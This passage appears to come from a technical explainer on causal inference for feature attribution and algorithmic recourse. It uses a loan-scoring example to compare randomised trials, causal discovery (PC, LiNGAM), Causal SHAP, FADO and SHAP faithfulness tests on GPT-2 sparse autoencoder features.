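Every calculation of what a raise would do for the applicant has relied on the savings equation. A real bank would have to find out whether salary affects savings, and by how much, though it may not need a whole causal graph to do so.

### Measuring one action

The most direct way to get causal knowledge is a randomised trial. Suppose an employer gives a random half of its staff a raise of 10,000, and a year later the bank runs its formula on everyone's salary and balance. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average apart from the raise and its effects, so the difference between their average scores estimates the total effect of the raise, whatever the graph looks like. That difference should be about 25,000 points if the savings equation holds, and about 10,000 if salary and balance only share a common cause.

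Scores in the population used so far have a standard deviation of about 64,000, so with 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 9,000. That is too large to tell 25,000 from 10,000 reliably. Comparing how much each person's score has changed since before the raise would remove much of this noise. A trial that handed out deposits and recorded repayments could also show whether savings themselves make repayment more likely or only indicate that a borrower is thrifty.

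A trial gives an average effect, for one action, on the people who took part. Often nobody can run one. Past records can take its place if they include all the direct causes of the feature that someone wants to change. Call the feature Xᵢ and its direct causes Z. Then

E[ f(X) | do(Xᵢ = x) ] = Σ E[ f(X) | Xᵢ = x, Z = z ] · P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the possible values z. In words, sort people into groups with the same z, find the average score of those with Xᵢ = x in each group, and average the results according to how common each group is in the whole population.

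When there are no hidden common causes, this follows from a formula in *Causal Shapley Values* that writes the probability of a complete set of feature values as a product with one factor per feature, P(xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ). An intervention on Xᵢ deletes only the factor P(xᵢ | z). This product also equals P(z) · P(xᵢ | z) · P(other features | xᵢ, z), so deleting the middle factor leaves the weights that the adjustment formula uses.

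If salary affects the balance, no other feature affects salary, so the formula reduces to the average score at each salary, which rises by 2.5 points per dollar. If the balance affects salary, Z is the balance, and comparing people with equal balances gives 1 point per dollar. If both depend on years of work experience, comparing people with equal experience also gives 1 point per dollar. The analyst therefore has to know what affects salary, but doesn't need to know its effects.

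Adjusting for anything downstream of Xᵢ would remove part of its effect from the estimate, as in the Table 2 fallacy. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 cases in which one feature affects the outcome only through another. The upstream feature's true effect averaged 1.08, but a regression on both features estimated it as zero.

### Graphs from experts and publications

Someone who wants to compare many actions needs more of the graph. Experts can often say which features come first even if they can't draw every arrow. Heskes and colleagues therefore designed causal Shapley values to work with a partial order. The user sorts the features into ordered groups, where earlier groups may affect later ones, and then specifies whether hidden common causes or mutual influence link the features within each group.

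This is enough to fill in the missing features after an intervention. The calculation draws each missing feature from its distribution given the features in earlier groups. It also uses the known features in the same group if the features in that group influence one another, but not if they only share a common cause.

Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* shows how to do this in shapr, the package for conditional Shapley values. The user lists the groups in order and sets confounding to true or false for each one. For the bike-rental model, the order is the time trend, the two seasonal variables, then the four weather variables, with confounding set to true only for the seasonal variables. Leaving both settings empty gives conditional Shapley values.

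Heskes and colleagues chose mutual influence for the weather variables because they did not know how to represent the relations among them. The software has no option for an unknown relation, and choosing mutual influence implies that changing the humidity would change the temperature. The scheme also assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups. For example, a user who places salary before the balance in the causal order cannot add that family wealth raises both. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who knows the complete causal structure cannot always calculate an effect from the data.

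In molecular biology, researchers can start from published networks. One from 2005 connects 11 signalling proteins and other molecules with 17 arrows. Flaxman and colleagues used it in a test but had to choose the strength of each arrow at random, because the diagram gives only directions. A bank is unlikely to find even a diagram like this for its applicants' finances.

### Graphs from data

Causal discovery means inferring the graph from the data. It usually starts from the assumption that, without hidden common causes, a feature is independent of everything not downstream of it once its direct causes are known. Each graph therefore implies certain independencies, which we can test for in the data. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them.

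The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C are Markov equivalent. In all three, A and C are related but become independent among cases with the same B. In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent but become related among cases with the same B.

With only salary and balance, neither direction of the arrow implies any independence, so the two graphs are equivalent. A third field might distinguish them. Suppose the bank also records inheritances and finds that people who inherit have larger balances but not higher salaries. If balance drove salary, these people would also earn more, so it seems that salary drives balance.

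But inheritances would also be unrelated to salary if work experience drove both salary and balance. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it would draw the arrow from salary to balance in both cases. The bank would then expect 2.5 points per dollar of salary when the true figure might be 1.

PC begins by linking every pair of features. It removes a link whenever a test finds the two features independent, either outright or among cases that have the same values for some other features. Then it looks for colliders, which show the direction of some links, and applies a few rules to direct more. The result usually leaves some links undirected, so it represents several possible graphs.

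Non-Gaussian noise can reveal some of these directions. LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, relies on a regression in the causal direction leaving an error that is independent of the cause. Suppose X1 and U are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 := X1 + U. Regressing X2 on X1 leaves the error U, which is independent of X1. Regressing X1 on X2 gives a slope of ½ and leaves the error (X1 − U)/2. This error is always 0 when X2 is −2 or 2, and always −1 or 1 when X2 is 0. It therefore depends on X2, which rules out X2 as the cause of X1.

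If the noise were Gaussian, both errors would be independent and comparing them would not identify the causal direction. Real salaries and balances tend to be skewed, which helps, but LiNGAM also requires linear equations and no hidden common causes.

### Causal SHAP

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines discovery and attribution. PC finds the links, and another algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of the arrows by regression. If some links are undirected, IDA returns an effect for each graph that remains possible. Given that the score comes last, it would return two effects for our applicant's salary, 2.5 and 1 points per dollar. The applicant would then know that the raise needed is either $10,000 or $25,000. Causal SHAP instead uses the mean effect, here 1.75, which is wrong whichever graph is true.

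The method then uses this graph to compute causal Shapley values. It multiplies each Shapley value by the feature's share of the effects, |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|, where Wᵢ is the feature's total effect. It then rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The multiplication counts effects twice, since the causal Shapley value already includes them. It also makes the result depend on the units. With the correct graph for the loan, the effects of 2.5 and 5 give salary a share of ⅓. The final values are about −19,500 for salary and −20,500 for the balance, so the balance ranks first. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first would make the shares equal and leave the values at −26,250 and −13,750, but the published formulas do not include that step.

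Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee. Coffee itself has no effect on the risk. A standard version of SHAP gave it a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. For smoking and stress, Causal SHAP came closest to the reference values. However, these were ordinary SHAP values from a model without coffee, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores match the effects of actions. (The errors in the paper, labelled as root mean squared errors, appear to be sums of squared errors. This does not change which method came first.)

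In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected heart risk only through body mass index. Causal SHAP again had the smallest error, but it gave diet less than half of its reference value and sleep about three fifths of its.

On real data about irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, Ng and colleagues added features to the model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and 0.6271, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The next best methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These leads are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was around 0.02. A method also scores well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not acting on those features would help a patient. They leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

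### The cost of a wrong equation or a wrong arrow

Suppose the bank believes the savings equation and tells the applicant to get a raise of 10,000. The result depends on what is actually true:

| What is true | Points per dollar of salary | Points gained from the raise | Score after the raise | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings rise by 0.3 per dollar | 2.5 | 25,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Savings rise by 0.1 per dollar | 1.5 | 15,000 | −10,000 | about 16,700 |
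| Salary and balance only share a common cause | 1 | 10,000 | −15,000 | 25,000 |

In the last two cases, the applicant does what the bank advised and the bank refuses again.

More data makes the estimate of the savings rate more precise. If the first graph is right, an estimate from 100 records would have a standard error of 0.04, which puts the raise needed between about 8,600 and 11,900. That error is small compared with the difference between 10,000 and 25,000, which no number of Gaussian records can resolve.

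An applicant who is unsure of the graph can also choose an action that depends less on it. The deposit is a good choice because 5,000 is enough in all three rows, and more than enough if the balance drives salary.

### Recourse with an uncertain model

The savings equation might also be right for people in general but wrong for this applicant. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that this problem can remain even with unlimited data. Randomised experiments do not remove it either. If the changed features affect other features, one can in general guarantee recourse only by knowing the true structural equations.

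Their proof uses two causal models that predict the same results for all observations and experiments but different outcomes for one person. A similar pair exists for the loan example. Suppose that in a second model, each person's deviation from average savings changes sign above a salary of 80,000, so that people who were thrifty at a low salary become spenders at a high one. Since the deviations are symmetric, the balances at every salary keep the same distribution, and a trial would give the same averages.

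An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 26,000 has 500 more than the average balance for that salary. Under the original equation, a raise of 8,000 brings the balance to 28,400 and the score to zero. If the deviation instead changes sign, so that the balance is 500 below the average for the new salary, the balance reaches only 27,400, the score is −5,000, and the bank refuses. Following the same people through a raise would help to tell the two models apart, but only if nothing else about them changed in the meantime.

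Without a guarantee, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that will probably work. They propose two methods, both of which take the graph as known. One assumes additive Gaussian noise but leaves the shape of each equation open. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to weigh many possible equations by how well they fit the data. For each possible action, this gives a distribution of the person's later features instead of a single forecast. With h as the model's estimated probability of a good outcome, the method picks the cheapest action for which

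average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ · (standard deviation of h).

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. In the loan example, suppose the savings rate has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (figures that are not from the paper), and the same rule applies to the score. A raise of r then adds 2.5r points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5r, so the smallest acceptable raise is 25,000 / (2.5 − 0.5γ).

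| γ | Recommended raise | Chance that the bank approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 12,500 | 84% |
| 2 | about 16,700 | 98% |

A raise based on the best estimate therefore fails half the time, even though the estimate is right on average. Allowing for error requires a larger raise but leaves the deposit at 5,000, because changing the balance doesn't change any other feature.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Because a raise changes the balance, the method can't use the balance to choose similar people, so it would predict that our applicant will have average savings for the new salary. It would recommend a raise of 9,000, which would leave this applicant 2,500 points short because their savings are slightly below average.

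In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, Karimi and colleagues found that methods that relied on a single best-guess model often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary. Averaging over possible equations allows for a savings rate of 0.1, but it still assumes the graph is correct, which it isn't if salary and balance only share a common cause.

### Learning from simulated causal models

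FADO, the method of Flaxman and colleagues, doesn't need a graph from the user. They generated a large number of artificial tables from causal models whose effects they could calculate, and trained a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone. Given a new table, the network estimates for every feature

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / (standard deviation of Y)

where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the total effect on the outcome, not on a model's output.

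The argument that several graphs can produce the same data also applies to FADO. Flaxman and colleagues show that an ideal version would then return an average over the possible models, weighted by how often they occur in the simulations. If the simulations contained only the first two loan graphs, equally often, the estimate for salary would be 1.75 points per dollar. That implies a raise of about $14,300, which is too small if the balance affects salary and larger than necessary if salary affects the balance.

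The simulations therefore replace the expert's graph. They come from 11 families of models without feedback loops. More than half of the tables have linear equations, and about one in six has a hidden common cause, always a single variable that affects three others. The noise takes one of seven shapes, most of them clearly non-Gaussian. A bank would have to judge whether its data resemble this mixture.

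To test the network, Flaxman and colleagues compared estimated and true effects across 500 new simulated models of each type. With five features, the correlations were:

| Method | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Nonlinear (small neural networks) | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
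| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

LiNGAM is almost perfect when its assumptions hold but does poorly on Gaussian or nonlinear data. SHAP and PC do no better than plain correlation in any column. FADO does well throughout, but it had an advantage because the test models came from the same families as its training data.

FADO did worse in tests with real data. In one marketing experiment, a company had emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing the outcome plus noise, so changing it could have no effect. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the email. In a test on an optical device with measured effects, FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to a sensor that has no effect on the outcome. It gave 0.66 to blue light, the strongest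 real cause, which had a true effect of 1.70.

Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. This test is easier than it sounds, because in a randomised trial a simple comparison of the two groups already estimates the treatment's effect.

Flaxman and colleagues say that FADO ranks features reliably but does not estimate the size of effects accurately. An applicant deciding how large a raise to ask for needs an accurate size. FADO's error estimates help somewhat, because they tend to be larger where the errors are larger, but for linear Gaussian data its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 39 per cent of the time. The intervals come from resampling the rows of the table, which cannot show whether a different graph would fit equally well.

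### Features inside a neural network

Researchers know the causal graph for the internal workings of a neural network. The network computes the numbers in each layer, called activations, from those in earlier layers, so the program gives the arrows and the trained weights give the equations. Researchers can record every activation, so there are no hidden common causes. They can also intervene by overwriting an activation and running the rest of the network again.

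This lets us measure direct and total effects separately. Suppose an activation a₁ enters the output with a weight of 1 and also feeds a later activation, a₂ := 0.3·a₁ + (other inputs), which has a weight of 5. Raising a₁ by 1 and rerunning everything after it changes the output by 2.5, the total effect. Raising a₁ by 1 while holding a₂ at its original value changes the output by 1, the direct effect. Language models have both direct and indirect routes to the output, because each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers take as input.

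Single activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers use sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. All the features at one layer are computed from the same activations, so none of them causes another. A change to one feature affects the output only through what the network computes afterwards.

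Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores identify the features that matter in such a case. They took 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) on these features to predict whether a film review is positive, then used SHAP to explain the probe. To measure causal effects, they changed a feature in the language model itself, by setting it to zero (ablation) or adding to it (steering), and recorded how much the probability of the word "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

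They steered each of 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active often enough. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated with the ranking by measured effect at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The attribution methods agreed much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network probe, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

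We can conclude little about SHAP from the direction result in the linear case, because the SHAP values were averaged over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of the difference is nearly random. The probe's weights, which do not have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured directions.

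SHAP values for individual sentences indicated the direction of effects better than the averages did, but not well enough to be useful. In an ablation test on 100 sentences, restricted to active features, their correlations with the signed effects were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

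The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured the language model, which may use different features to judge a review. The low correlations show that an explanation of the probe is an unreliable guide to steering the model, but not how much of the failure is due to SHAP. Testing all 116 candidate features directly was practical. For all 32,768 features, attributions could help to choose which ones to test first, but with a correlation below 0.3, a short list would probably miss many of the features that matter.
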